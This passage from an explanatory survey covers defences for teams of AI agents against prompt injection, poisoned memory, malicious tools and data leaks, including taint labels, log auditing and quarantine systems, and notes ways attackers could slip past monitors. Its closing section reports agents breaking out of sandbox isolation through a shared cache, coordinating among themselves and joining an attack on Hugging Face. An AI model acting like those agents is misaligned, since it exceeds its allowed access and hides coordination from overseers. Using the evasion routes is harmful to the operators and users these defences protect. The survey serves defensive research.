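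Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Many failures came from plans that couldn't adapt. In some, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The orchestrator's planner had written its program before this answer arrived, so the program continued with the wrong data. An ordinary orchestrator could have read the answer and noticed that the dates were wrong.

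The protocol keeps the team's topology but changes what its links can do. In a star, the orchestrator's planner no longer reads the workers' reports, so a worker can give it false data to pass on but can't give it instructions. The faults that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's tracking are more serious in this protocol, because the interpreter uses the same tracking to keep untrusted text out of messages.

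So far, the guarantee covers only trees in which every agent starts each call with an empty history. If an agent remembered earlier calls, its planner might read untrusted text in its own past answers. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the protocol could extend to agents with several superiors, but they have no proof for teams that share memory, exchange messages as equals or pass information in loops. Debate would be especially hard to fit into the protocol because its purpose is to let agents change their minds after reading one another's arguments.

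## Tracking untrusted text with labels

Information-flow control is more permissive than Multi-CaMeL, which never lets a planner read untrusted text. Software labels every item of data, works out a label for anything derived from it, and allows a tool call only if the labels on its inputs permit the call. CaMeL's tags are one example of these labels. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave the method its standard mathematical form.

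### Integrity and confidentiality

An integrity label records who may have influenced an item, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. A competitor's web page is untrusted and public, while a company's own cost figures are trusted and secret. When a program combines items, the result gets the least trusted integrity label and the most secret confidentiality label of those items. A report based on both the page and the figures is therefore untrusted and secret.

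In Denning's model, such labels form a lattice. For tracking purposes, this means that some labels are more restrictive than others, and that any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Neither "untrusted, public" nor "trusted, secret" is more restrictive than the other. Their join, written with the symbol ⊔, is

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

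*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that labels can also name people. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a text derived from both. An integrity label lists everyone who may have written part of the item, so the list grows when items combine.

Two policies use these labels. One allows an action that can do damage only if its inputs are trusted. The other, a confidentiality policy, allows text to leave through a channel only if everyone who reads that channel is permitted to read the text. The confidentiality policy alone wouldn't stop an injection from taking over an agent, but it would limit what the attacker could learn.

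### One web page and five agents

Suppose an orchestrator directs a web reader, a database agent, a writer and a mail agent. The user asks the team to compare the company's costs with a competitor's prices and email the result to the sales staff. Nobody can easily tell which parts of the context a model used, so the safe rule is to label everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in its context.

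| Step | Agent | Integrity of its context | Who may read what it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the user's request | Orchestrator | Trusted | Anyone |
| Reads the competitor's page | Web reader | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Reads the cost figures | Database agent | Trusted | Sales staff |
| Reads both reports | Orchestrator | Untrusted | Sales staff |
| Reads the request for a draft | Writer | Untrusted | Sales staff |
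| Reads the request to send the draft | Mail agent | Untrusted | Sales staff |

The mail agent now has a harmless report for people who are entitled to read it. The confidentiality check passes, but the integrity check blocks the email. Even the recipients' addresses count as untrusted, although the user supplied them, because they reached the mail agent through the orchestrator. If the orchestrator then asks the web reader for another price, the web reader's context becomes secret, so it can no longer query a search engine. After one more message to the database agent, all five agents carry the most restrictive label. These restrictions apply even if the page contains no injection.

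In this star, the taint takes two messages to spread from the web reader to another worker. In a chain of five agents with the web reader at one end, it takes four messages to reach the other end, and in a mesh the web reader can taint each colleague with one message. Under the safe rule, an agent is tainted exactly when a sequence of messages connects it to the page, so a designer could have identified the tainted agents from the communication graph. The labels add only information about timing, since anything an agent wrote before it became tainted stays trusted.

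Researchers call this over-tainting label creep, and it reduces the number of tasks that even a single agent can complete. Costa and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. Averaged across the benchmark's four settings, an ordinary agent completed 84% of the tasks, and 42% once software enforced the policies. On the Slack tasks, completion fell from 93% to 20%.

### Hiding text until the planner needs it

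FIDES, a design by Costa and colleagues, reduces over-tainting by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context. The FIDES planner chooses one step at a time, unlike CaMeL's. Suppose a user asks it to read the latest three emails and create a calendar entry if one contains a meeting request.

1. The planner calls the mail tool. Software labels each field of the result, shows the planner the trusted fields and replaces each untrusted one with the name of a variable. The planner's context therefore stays trusted.
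2. The planner has an isolated reader answer yes or no to whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer goes into a new variable.
3. The planner opens that variable. Its context now contains untrusted data, but only a single yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader extract the date and the participants into another variable, and passes that variable to the calendar tool without opening it.
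5. The software checks the labels on the call against the policy.

To let step 5 succeed, FIDES adds the data's type to each label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted free text. The type limits what each answer can contain but not how many answers the planner collects, because the join of two yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label. A planner that asks 20 yes-or-no questions about a web page could receive 20 bits chosen by an attacker, under the same label as a single answer.

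Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo without the restricted answer formats, which they found unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks. The table shows the number of successful attacks, after they checked the benchmark's scoring by hand, and average task completion without attacks.

| Design, using GPT-4o | Attacks, policies off | Attacks, policies on | Tasks, policies off | Tasks, policies on |
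|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| All tool results hidden, no reader | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The policies protect FIDES, since without them the planner can open an untrusted variable and continue. Hiding text reduces the performance lost to the policies, which is 11 percentage points for FIDES and 42 for the ordinary agent.

However, hiding text can also make an agent complete fewer tasks. Even with the policies off, FIDES's completion rate was 24 points lower than the ordinary agent's, partly because GPT-4o confused the names of variables or made needless calls that tainted its context. With the policies on, FIDES led the ordinary agent by 8 points using GPT-4o and by 16 using o1, a stronger reasoning model. Hiding text therefore probably hurts performance less as models improve, and both of these models are now old.

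Some of the blocked tasks are false alarms only loosely speaking. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy is meant to prevent. Another banking task required the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It should have failed, because the transaction's description was untrusted and hidden. But GPT-4o judged the transaction suspicious from its amount, which was trusted, and changed the password without breaking any rule.

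The zeros in the table mean that no attack did anything the policies forbid. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES with the policies on, but Costa and colleagues rejected such cases when, for example, the policy allowed the action, as it did for Slack messages without links, or the injection had changed only the wording of a text. The zeros also depend on knowing where the benchmark plants its injections, because Costa and colleagues marked those fields as untrusted. An operator has no such list, and an attacker could use any field that the operator wrongly trusts.

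### What a secret can reveal without being copied

Costa and colleagues prove that, with the right policy, no secret text flows directly into anything an outsider can read. The result holds whatever an attacker writes, as long as the labels and the software are correct. It doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Preventing such inferences would mean banning almost every publicly visible action after an agent might have read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

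Agents can reveal secrets without writing them down. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an outsider gives an assistant a list of real and invented personal records and asks it to tidy the list. The assistant refuses to delete the real records, so the outsider learns which ones are real. This attack and two others extracted 44% to 76% of the protected items from an assistant whose only defence was a carefully written instruction to obtain consent.

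Their own defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share data outside the assistant's model. It held leaks to between 0% and 3.3% while the assistant completed 72% of harmless tasks, compared with 76% for the best of the other defences. However, the last check relies on a separate language model to compare the proposed output with the protected records, so FlowSeal does not guarantee the low leak rate measured in their tests. Shim and colleagues also leave prompt injection out of their threat model.

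### Reconstructing influence from the log

Another approach is to let agents work freely and determine afterwards which texts influenced which actions. NeuroTaint, presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), does this from an agent's log. It searches the contents of every risky tool call for traces of each untrusted source, looking first for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, and then for passages with a similar meaning.

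Text may influence an agent without leaving such a trace. For example, a poisoned search result might lead an agent to send its findings to an outside address, without any of the result's words appearing in what the agent sends. When NeuroTaint finds no trace, it has a language model judge whether the agent would have made the same call if the source's text had been neutral.

Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks to test NeuroTaint. In half of them, untrusted text was meant to influence a risky call. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 influences and raised a false alarm in 16 of the other 200 scenarios. In ten of the misses, rewording or a delay had weakened the trace. This is worrying for teams of agents, since each agent that passes on a text may reword it. Most false alarms came from outputs that shared the source's topic or contained facts the model could have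 known anyway. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the alarms, it dismissed all 16 false ones but also eight real ones.

Cai and colleagues report that FIDES did far worse on the same scenarios, with 92 misses and 106 false alarms. These results are weak evidence about FIDES as its designers describe it. That design taints everything a model writes after reading untrusted text, so it should miss very little within one session. But the version in this comparison flagged nothing on four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its misses.

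NeuroTaint's miss rate depends on the agent it audits. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the intended influences. Some of the misses were probably attacks that the model refused, because the benchmark counts an intended influence as a miss even if it never happened.

An attacker could exploit the fact that NeuroTaint's neutral-text test replaces only one source at a time. If two web pages carry the same instruction, replacing either leaves the other in place, and the agent's decision may not change. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing one of several interchangeable copies has no effect. It also measures how often a simple removal test ranks a text that the model used above one that it didn't. Adding two extra copies of the used text to the prompt lowered this rate from at least 93% to between 54% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

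NeuroTaint works on finished logs, so it doesn't affect how many tasks an agent completes, but it also can't prevent the harm it finds.

### Dropping labels at a known error rate

Sightline works on single model calls and is fast enough to use while an agent is running. In calls that Xu and colleagues collected from 2,103 groups of related software repositories, 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the model's output, so tainting every output with every input is wrong for about one input in eight. Even one unused web page taints the answer, which then taints every agent that reads it.

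As it produces output, a language model gives each earlier part of the text an attention weight, which sets how much it draws on that part. Xu and colleagues prove that, in a standard model and for small changes, an input can affect the output only through attention. Software could therefore safely drop the label of any input that got no attention, but in practice models give every input at least a little. A second proof shows that even an input with a vanishingly small weight can decide the answer. A heavily weighted input may also go unused, since a model can attend to a separator between two passages without taking any information from it. Because attention weights alone can't show which inputs mattered, Sightline relies on statistics.

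1. It runs the model once more over the recorded prompt and output, and notes how much attention each input receives in each part of the network. For a closed model, an open one can stand in.
2. A classifier trained on labelled examples turns these weights into a score for how likely it is that the output used the input.
3. From each of about 1,000 groups of repositories, it takes the score of one randomly chosen input that the output did use. The tenth-lowest of these scores becomes the threshold.
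4. In new calls, it drops the label of any input that scores below the threshold.

If new calls come from the same distribution as the old ones, an input that influenced the output has at most a 10/1,001 chance, or just under 1%, of falling below the threshold. In tests on four models, Sightline missed about 1% of true influences. It removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, while the best of seven rival methods removed 22% to 38%. The tests relied on three language models to identify which inputs had influenced the output, so any mistakes those models shared would affect these figures.

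Xu and colleagues also replayed 120 tool-calling steps of a small agent under attack in AgentDojo, this time with a target miss rate of 5%. Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the true influences. A policy that used the remaining labels blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack, but with so few calls, the true escape rate could be as high as about 8%. The agent didn't act on the new labels, so the replay didn't measure how many more tasks it would have completed with them.

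### When someone chooses the text

Like the FIDES guarantee, the 1% limit is supported by a theorem, but it applies only to the average over calls that resemble the calibration data. An attacker need not send typical text and could look for wording that influences the model while scoring low. Xu and colleagues report no test against such an attacker. NeuroTaint's 6.5% miss rate was measured only on the scenarios in its benchmark, and no theorem supports it.

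Small error rates also add up. If a text passes through five agents and each step has a 1% chance of losing its label, the chance of losing the label somewhere along the way is up to 5%. Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success further. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of removing the label, 69 attempts would have an even chance of removing it at least once.

An operator could therefore keep the strict rule for actions such as running code or moving money, and use estimated labels where mistakes are easy to undo. That would recover only part of the lost usefulness, because users often want the agent to take the dangerous actions.

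### When labelled text changes hands

Labels protect a team of agents only while they stay attached to the text. FIDES treats a user's message as trusted and public by default, so if an agent's software treats another agent as its user, that agent's requests lose their labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this problem, called boundary laundering, between agents running CaMeL.

Stored text can lose its label too. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast, and days later a new session retrieves it and copies it into a report. If the labels existed only in the first session's software, the forecast would come back unmarked. NeuroTaint saves the label with the stored text and restores it on retrieval. In a file shared by the whole team, each entry needs its own label, because with a single label for the file, one tainted entry would taint every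 agent that opens it.

*AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports an early trial of restrictions on both messages and memory, run on four topologies. Its system assigns fixed access levels instead of tracking taint. An agent may write only to agents at its own level or below, and each agent's memory has a separate compartment for every level. The table shows how closely the system's output resembled the private information it was meant to protect, on a scale where 100 is identical. Each figure is an average over teams of four to ten agents.

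| Topology | Without AgentSafe | With AgentSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 62 | 42 |
| Ring | 58 | 43 |
| Binary tree | 64 | 44 |
| Mesh | 57 | 42 |

The restrictions helped by a similar amount in every topology, as expected of a rule that depends only on the two agents on a link. The differences between topologies are too small to interpret, since the score in the ring without AgentSafe ranged from 44 to 78 depending on the number of agents. A score of 42 doesn't mean that 42% of the information leaked, because unrelated texts about similar subjects can resemble each other.

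AgentSafe's protection weakened over long conversations. After five turns, it stopped 77% of attacks that used a false identity, compared with 31% without it. After 50 turns, it stopped 46%, compared with 23% without it. The rule about levels is exact, but AgentSafe also uses a language model to check identities and a similarity score to judge whether a message is legitimate, and those checks can fail. Mao and colleagues don't report how many ordinary tasks the teams completed.

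Fixed levels work poorly for a team with a web reader. If the web reader has a lower level than the orchestrator, it isn't allowed to report what it found. If they have the same level, the rule doesn't stop an injection from passing between them. An agent also keeps its level after reading a malicious page, so an infected orchestrator could still write to every agent below it.

Mao and colleagues' agents all belonged to one system. When text passes between organisations, the recipient must also decide whether to believe the sender's labels. A label that lists who may have written a text would be more useful than one that only marks it as "trusted", because the recipient could then decide for itself whether to trust those people. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, found that few systems protect their records against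 tampering. It lists tracing across several agents and through memory as open problems.

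## Quarantine after an alarm

Quarantine restricts agents only after an alarm, whereas labels and privilege separation restrict them all the time. When the alarm goes off, software stops or cuts off agents, messages or pending actions. Agents can work freely until then, but an infection can also spread freely.

A full response has five steps.

1. Detect that something is wrong, for example because an agent's messages look suspicious.
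2. Locate the source, since the agent that set off the alarm may only have repeated what another told it.
3. Find everything the source has reached, including stored files and tasks that haven't started yet.
4. Cut the paths from there to anything that can do damage.
5. Restore the work that the infection spoiled or the cut interrupted.

### Detectors that read the message graph

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs a detector after each round of discussion. The detector converts what each agent has written, and what each pair has exchanged, into lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the text. A graph neural network, a model that combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours, then estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker. Before the next round, the software removes every outgoing link from suspected agents.

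The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3 agents answering commonsense questions while some of them argued for wrong answers. The attack success rate is the share of all agents that behaved maliciously or answered incorrectly, so it includes ordinary mistakes and is above zero before the agents exchange any messages.

| Topology | Before any messages | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
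|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 24% | 55% | 31% |
| Tree | 25% | 63% | 29% |
| Star | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| Random links | 24% | 76% | 32% |

Without a defence, wrong answers spread much further in the star and the random graphs than in the chain. G-Safeguard removed nearly all of that difference. It also worked in teams larger than the eight-agent teams it was trained on. In a team of 65 agents, it lowered the attack success rate after three rounds from 51% to 12%.

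Results were less consistent for attacks through tools. In a chain of GPT-4o mini agents, G-Safeguard lowered the rate from 37% to 3%. Among Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, the rate was 3 to 8 percentage points higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies. The detector's training on GPT-4o mini's messages doesn't by itself explain this failure, because in memory attacks the detector identified attackers better among Haiku agents than among GPT-4o mini agents.

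Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. In a mesh, every honest agent can read the attacker's message in a single round.

### Agents that stay infected

Agents that an attacker has converted can keep spreading its claim after the software cuts the attacker off. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a defence that acted only on the attackers with one that also treated the converted agents. After three rounds, the attack success rate under the attacker-only defence was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for malicious tools.

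INFA-Guard estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. It counts an agent as infected if the agent resisted the attack at first and later gave in. The agent doesn't have to convince any others to count as infected, although in a debate it shows its answer to its neighbours anyway.

The detector also uses the communication graph to check its results. An infection has to arrive over a link, so if an agent looks infected but has no suspicious neighbour, the detector has probably either raised a false alarm or missed an infected neighbour. INFA-Guard clears the agent if it is more than two links from any suspected attacker and its estimated probability of infection isn't rising much. Otherwise, INFA-Guard flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour.

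INFA-Guard keeps the links between agents, which preserves the paths that honest agents need to correct one another. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least suspicious, including that agent's instructions, memory and tools, and has a language model rewrite the infected agents' replies. But copying an agent works only if the agents are interchangeable, as in a debate. If the attacker has taken over a team's only web reader, a copy of the database agent can't do the web reader's job.

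In teams of GPT-4o mini agents with random links, tool attacks succeeded against 68% of agents without a defence, 13% with G-Safeguard and 2% with INFA-Guard. For commonsense questions, the figures were 59%, 32% and 23%. Some of INFA-Guard's advantage may come from the rewriting model. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is stronger than the agents it was correcting, and prompted it to give the correct answer.

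### Tracing the chain and replaying it

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces an infection across rounds by searching a graph that has a separate node for each agent in each round. Edges connect each node to the same agent's node in the next round and to the agents that used its messages.

1. A small model scores every node by how risky the agent's reply looks.
2. Starting from the nodes with the highest scores, an inspector model reads the messages, memories and tool results around them. It adds one neighbouring node at a time until it decides to stop.
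3. Another model judges whether each node in the resulting group is harmful, and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself.
4. The harmful nodes with no harmful node before them count as the sources. PropGuard repairs these, for example by cleaning a memory or running a tool again.
5. The agents that depended on a source repeat their later work in the original order, using the corrected input.

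Yan and colleagues trained the inspector only on random graphs and then tested it on four topologies. The table gives attack success rates for GPT-4o mini agents after three rounds.

| Attack and topology | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, chain | 52% | 27% | 30% | 16% |
| Wrong answers, tree | 50% | 27% | 25% | 18% |
| Wrong answers, star | 56% | 25% | 25% | 21% |
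| Wrong answers, random links | 45% | 27% | 29% | 18% |
| Tools, chain | 44% | 27% | 20% | 6% |
| Tools, tree | 48% | 21% | 20% | 8% |
| Tools, star | 41% | 16% | 18% | 9% |
| Tools, random links | 48% | 25% | 18% | 7% |

PropGuard had the lowest rate in every row, but its own developers ran the comparison. INFA-Guard did much worse here than in its developers' tests. Tool attacks reached 18% of agents in random graphs despite INFA-Guard, compared with the 2% that Zhou and colleagues reported. Against wrong answers, INFA-Guard was no better overall than G-Safeguard. PropGuard's lead might also shrink if other researchers tested it.

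Repairing the source preserved more useful work than removing it. When Yan and colleagues replaced repair with removal on random graphs, the share of tool-attack tasks in which most agents resisted fell from 97% to 87%. On commonsense questions, the majority's accuracy fell from 83% to 77%. These differences are small. The scores are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 tasks per setting, so the second gap would amount to four questions.

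### The cost of false alarms

Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard's recognition accuracy exceeded 75% in most of the memory-attack tests and 80% in teams where agents played different roles. Accuracy is a poor guide to false alarms. If it means the share of agents classified correctly, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 87.5% in a team of eight with one attacker. Zhou and colleagues describe how INFA-Guard clears agents but don't measure how often it flags honest ones. PropGuard's third step is also partly meant to clear honest agents, and removing it lowered the majority's accuracy on commonsense questions from 83% to 75%.

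Even a low false-alarm rate matters when a detector checks every agent in every round. Suppose it wrongly flags an honest agent in 2% of checks. With seven honest agents and ten rounds, it makes 70 checks, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 76% if the errors are independent (1 − 0.98⁷⁰).

False alarms also reduce a team's ability to reach agreement. A mesh of seven agents tolerates two Byzantine ones, but if the software silences two honest agents, the remaining five tolerate only one. A detector that often makes this mistake could do more harm than a rare attack.

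### A record of who read what

Replaying a discussion works only if its results haven't left the team. If an agent has already unlocked a door, correcting the agent's memory won't relock the door. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to stop such actions before they happen. Airlock can raise some alarms itself, such as when an agent exceeds its permissions, but its main task starts when an alarm identifies a faulty output.

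Each computer in the system runs a trusted program that handles all of its agents' messages, shared files and device commands. Agents never hold the device passwords, so they have to go through this program, which logs everything they do. A coordinator combines the logs into a provenance graph, which shows the earlier outputs that each computation (one run of an agent on one task) read. The graph also links successive runs that share a memory, because a bad claim can pass between them.

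After an alarm, Airlock marks the faulty output as tainted and follows these links forward. A computation v becomes tainted if it used something from a tainted computation u, provided that

time u became tainted ≤ time v used u's output

Suppose an agent sends Ana's assistant a report at 10:00, reads a corrupted schedule at 10:05 and writes to Ben's assistant at 10:10. If both assistants read their messages immediately, only Ben's becomes tainted. An investigator who had only the communication graph would suspect both, since the agent can write to either.

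Like the safe rule for information-flow labels, Airlock assumes a computation used everything it received, unless the computation declares which inputs it used. But Airlock starts from one output that an alarm has identified as faulty, so ordinary web pages don't taint the whole team.

### Full quarantine and the optimised cut

Airlock has two levels of containment. Full quarantine, the default, pauses every tainted computation, removes its permission to act and blocks its outputs and pending actions. The only calculation it needs is tracing the taint.

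The optimised cut aims to stop the dangerous actions while interrupting less other work. It can pause a whole task, hold one message, or withdraw permission to operate one device. Each measure has a weight, which estimates how much healthy work it would interrupt. Airlock searches for the set of measures with the lowest total weight that cuts every path from tainted computations to the actions the operator wants to protect. This weighted problem is related to the minimum cut in Menger's theorem.

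The provenance graph can't be the graph that Airlock cuts, because it records events that have already happened. Airlock instead draws a graph of running tasks, unread messages and pending actions, plus the next steps that each agent's permissions allow. A measure counts as blocking a step only if it can take effect in time:

current time + planning allowance + delay in reaching the computer < earliest time of the step

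The planning allowance is 50 milliseconds and the default estimate of the delay is 400, so a measure needs at least 450 milliseconds to take effect. Suppose a tainted message will reach the agent that controls a lamp in 300 milliseconds, and the agent will issue a command two seconds later. Holding the message might interrupt the least work, but the order to hold it would arrive too late. The calculation therefore assigns no benefit to holding the message and can select blocking the lamp command instead.

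Finding the optimal set of measures is computationally hard in general because one measure may block several steps. The problem becomes easy when each agent's measures are nested, as when pausing a task also stops all its actions, including its device commands. Airlock's measures usually have this structure, and the calculation itself then takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

The delay estimate can be wrong. In the main tests, 1% of orders to the busiest computer took about 2.3 seconds or longer. Agents also keep producing new messages while Airlock works, so it makes the cut in three stages.

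1. It applies the first cut and marks every computation that the taint can still reach, so that anything new from these computations waits for approval. If time is short, it also holds everything that could carry the taint further.
2. It waits until every computer involved has confirmed its orders and the coordinator has read the logs up to that point. Airlock then checks that the cut really separates the tainted computations from the protected actions.
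3. It recalculates the cheapest cut and lifts the other temporary holds, but only where the separation remains complete.

Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted computation can carry out a protected action after the second stage. The proof doesn't cover actions between the alarm and that point. The median wait in their main tests was 0.18 seconds.

### A smart home after a late alarm

In one of Zhan and colleagues' examples, a planner gives a household assistant a schedule with a corrupted entry. The assistant receives a request every two seconds, and 30% of requests make it operate a desk lamp. The assistant keeps its memory between requests, so reading the schedule once taints everything it does afterwards. A separate automation agent operates two other devices and never reads the schedule.

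The late alarm comes 15 seconds after the assistant starts work. By then, 15 of the 81 tasks are tainted and the assistant has sent seven tainted lamp commands. Without containment, it will send thirteen more, the first 7.6 seconds after the alarm. The table compares results after the alarm under each policy, averaged over five runs.

| Policy | Tainted lamp commands | Tainted answers to users | Correct answers | Automation commands |
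|---|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future links, as G-Safeguard would | 11 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule doesn't help because the assistant has already read it. Cancelling pending commands wouldn't help much either, because the assistant hasn't written most of the harmful ones yet. In seven other workflows with late alarms, 76 harmful actions were still preventable when the alarm came, and agents had issued only one of them.

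The optimised cut removes only the assistant's permission to operate the lamp. The assistant can still answer users, but its answers come from a corrupted memory and none count as correct. Zhan and colleagues had configured Airlock to treat these answers as not needing protection. An operator who thinks they do would prefer full quarantine, which in this example performs exactly as well as stopping the planner's team.

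The ranking changes when the alarm comes before the assistant has read the schedule. Simply blocking the schedule then prevents every tainted lamp command and leaves all 45 answers correct. Both forms of Airlock also prevent the lamp commands, but they average only nine correct answers, because only one run in five had their block in place before the assistant read the schedule.

Zhan and colleagues also tested Airlock on physical lamps in four rooms, using six combinations of language models and a corrupted calendar booking. Models that read the booking always treated it as true. After the alarm, Airlock stopped every wrong lamp command and announcement. When the corrupted booking reached the whole team, the optimised cut let the user's assistant answer five of six questions correctly, while full quarantine left all six unanswered. The assistant was tainted in these runs too, but only one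 question concerned the affected room. Taint shows that an agent was exposed to a fault, but what it writes afterwards may still be correct.

### How much healthy work survives

The seven other workflows show when tracing is worthwhile. Each has seven agents on three sites, and the faulty output often crosses from one part of the team to another. The table shows the number of runs in which no tainted computation carried out a protected action after the alarm, and the median share of healthy work that agents finished without repeating it. The last column comes from ten runs of one workflow under dense spread, in which tainted computations kept taking unplanned actions and starting new tasks.

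| Policy | Runs without a harmful action, of 54 | Healthy work kept | Healthy work kept under dense spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output | 3 | 100% | Failed in all 10 runs |
| Cut the faulty agent's future links | 12 | 100% | Not tested |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% | 54% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% | Not tested |
| Stop every later task that depends on the source | 54 | 38% | 25% |
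| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% | 54% |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 54 | 100% | 100% |

Policies that act only on the source preserve healthy work but usually take effect too late. Blocking everything downstream is safe but stops tasks the fault never affected. Airlock avoids much of this loss because it identifies which computations read the faulty output.

Comparing medians overstates how much the choice between Airlock's two levels matters. In a run-by-run comparison, the optimised cut kept only 4.3 percentage points more healthy work on average, which could be due to chance. In 1,860 pairs of simulated runs with spreading faults, it kept 0.8 points less, although it prevented harmful actions slightly more often. Its advantage under dense spread was 46 points in all ten runs, but they all used the same workflow at the highest rate of spread.

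Airlock's range of measures contributes more to this advantage than its minimum-cut calculation does. A simpler method that picked measures causing little disruption, one at a time, prevented every harmful action in the 54 runs and kept a median of 100% of the healthy work.

Accounting for deadlines made a difference only when orders were slow. Zhan and colleagues added delays of one and four seconds and compared the optimised cut with a version that ignored deadlines. At four seconds, the version that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in one of 12 runs, while the optimised cut let none through. This agrees with the theory, but one failure is very little evidence.

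### What Airlock takes for granted

In most of these tests, the alarm correctly identifies the faulty output. A real detector might pick up only a symptom further along. When Zhan and colleagues gave Airlock a single symptom in each of 36 runs, it always ranked the affected computation first and the true source second. Starting the quarantine from the first candidate prevented later harm in 27 runs. It failed in all nine runs of a workflow in which the source had also fed other branches. An operator could quarantine several candidates at once, but that would stop more healthy work.

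Airlock's guarantee also requires all messages and protected actions to pass through the monitoring programs. If agents can reach an unmonitored store, such as the shared cache that OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging Face attack, a tainted agent could infect another through it without the provenance graph recording the link.

The third assumption is that the fault doesn't adapt to evade containment. Zhan and colleagues count injected instructions as faults but exclude agents that target the enforcement system. Under full quarantine, such an agent could disable the team without escaping containment. If it wrote to a file that every other agent reads, it would taint them all, and Airlock would shut down the whole team.

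Zhan and colleagues put Airlock's current limit at roughly ten agents on three computers. With 63 agents, the coordinator fell so far behind in reading the logs that typical delays reached 27 to 91 seconds, and harmful actions still occurred after the alarm in 21 of 22 runs. Airlock never reported the fault as contained in these runs and didn't release any holds early, but it couldn't trace outputs in log entries it hadn't yet read.

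All of this evidence comes from a preprint by Airlock's developers, who also adapted the competing policies to their platform. The version of G-Safeguard in their comparison received the correct alarm and cut the faulty agent's links, so its result measures how well cutting those links works, not how well its detector works. Zhan and colleagues did write down predictions before each set of tests, and they report several that failed.

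### Restoring the team

Stopping an infected agent doesn't remove the infection from its memory. After a late alarm, the smart-home assistant could no longer answer correctly under any policy. Airlock doesn't repair memories. PropGuard can clean a memory and repeat the affected work, but Yan and colleagues tested it on questions and simulated tools, where repeating a step is harmless.

Rerunning work after a fault can repeat real actions, which is harmless when switching on a lamp but not when sending a payment. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can return a whole workflow to a point saved before the fault and run it again. In Zhan and colleagues' comparison, this prevented harmful actions in all 24 faulty runs, but agents kept a median of only 16% of their healthy work without repeating it. They reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions outside the system.

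Someone also has to decide when the quarantine can end. Zhan and colleagues had Airlock monitor three coding agents revising a document together, one as author and two as reviewers. After one reviewer received an outdated version three times, Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on the team's message board as tainted. When an agent read a tainted entry to correct it, the correction became tainted too. Airlock could not detect a successful repair, so a person would have to check the corrected document and declare it clean.

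## What incidents show about isolation in practice

The tests and designs described so far start from a known communication graph. In a running system, agents may find links the operator never planned. The best-documented case comes from OpenAI, which intended the agents to have no links to one another.

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to exploit a specific flaw in a program. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet. OpenAI ran the agents without some of the safeguards used in its products, in order to measure what the models could do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

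Three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI working from a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Most of the transcripts were far too long for a person to read in full, so the investigators left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Because these agents made mistakes, the message counts are more reliable than the findings about why agents acted as they did.

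### One store that every agent could reach

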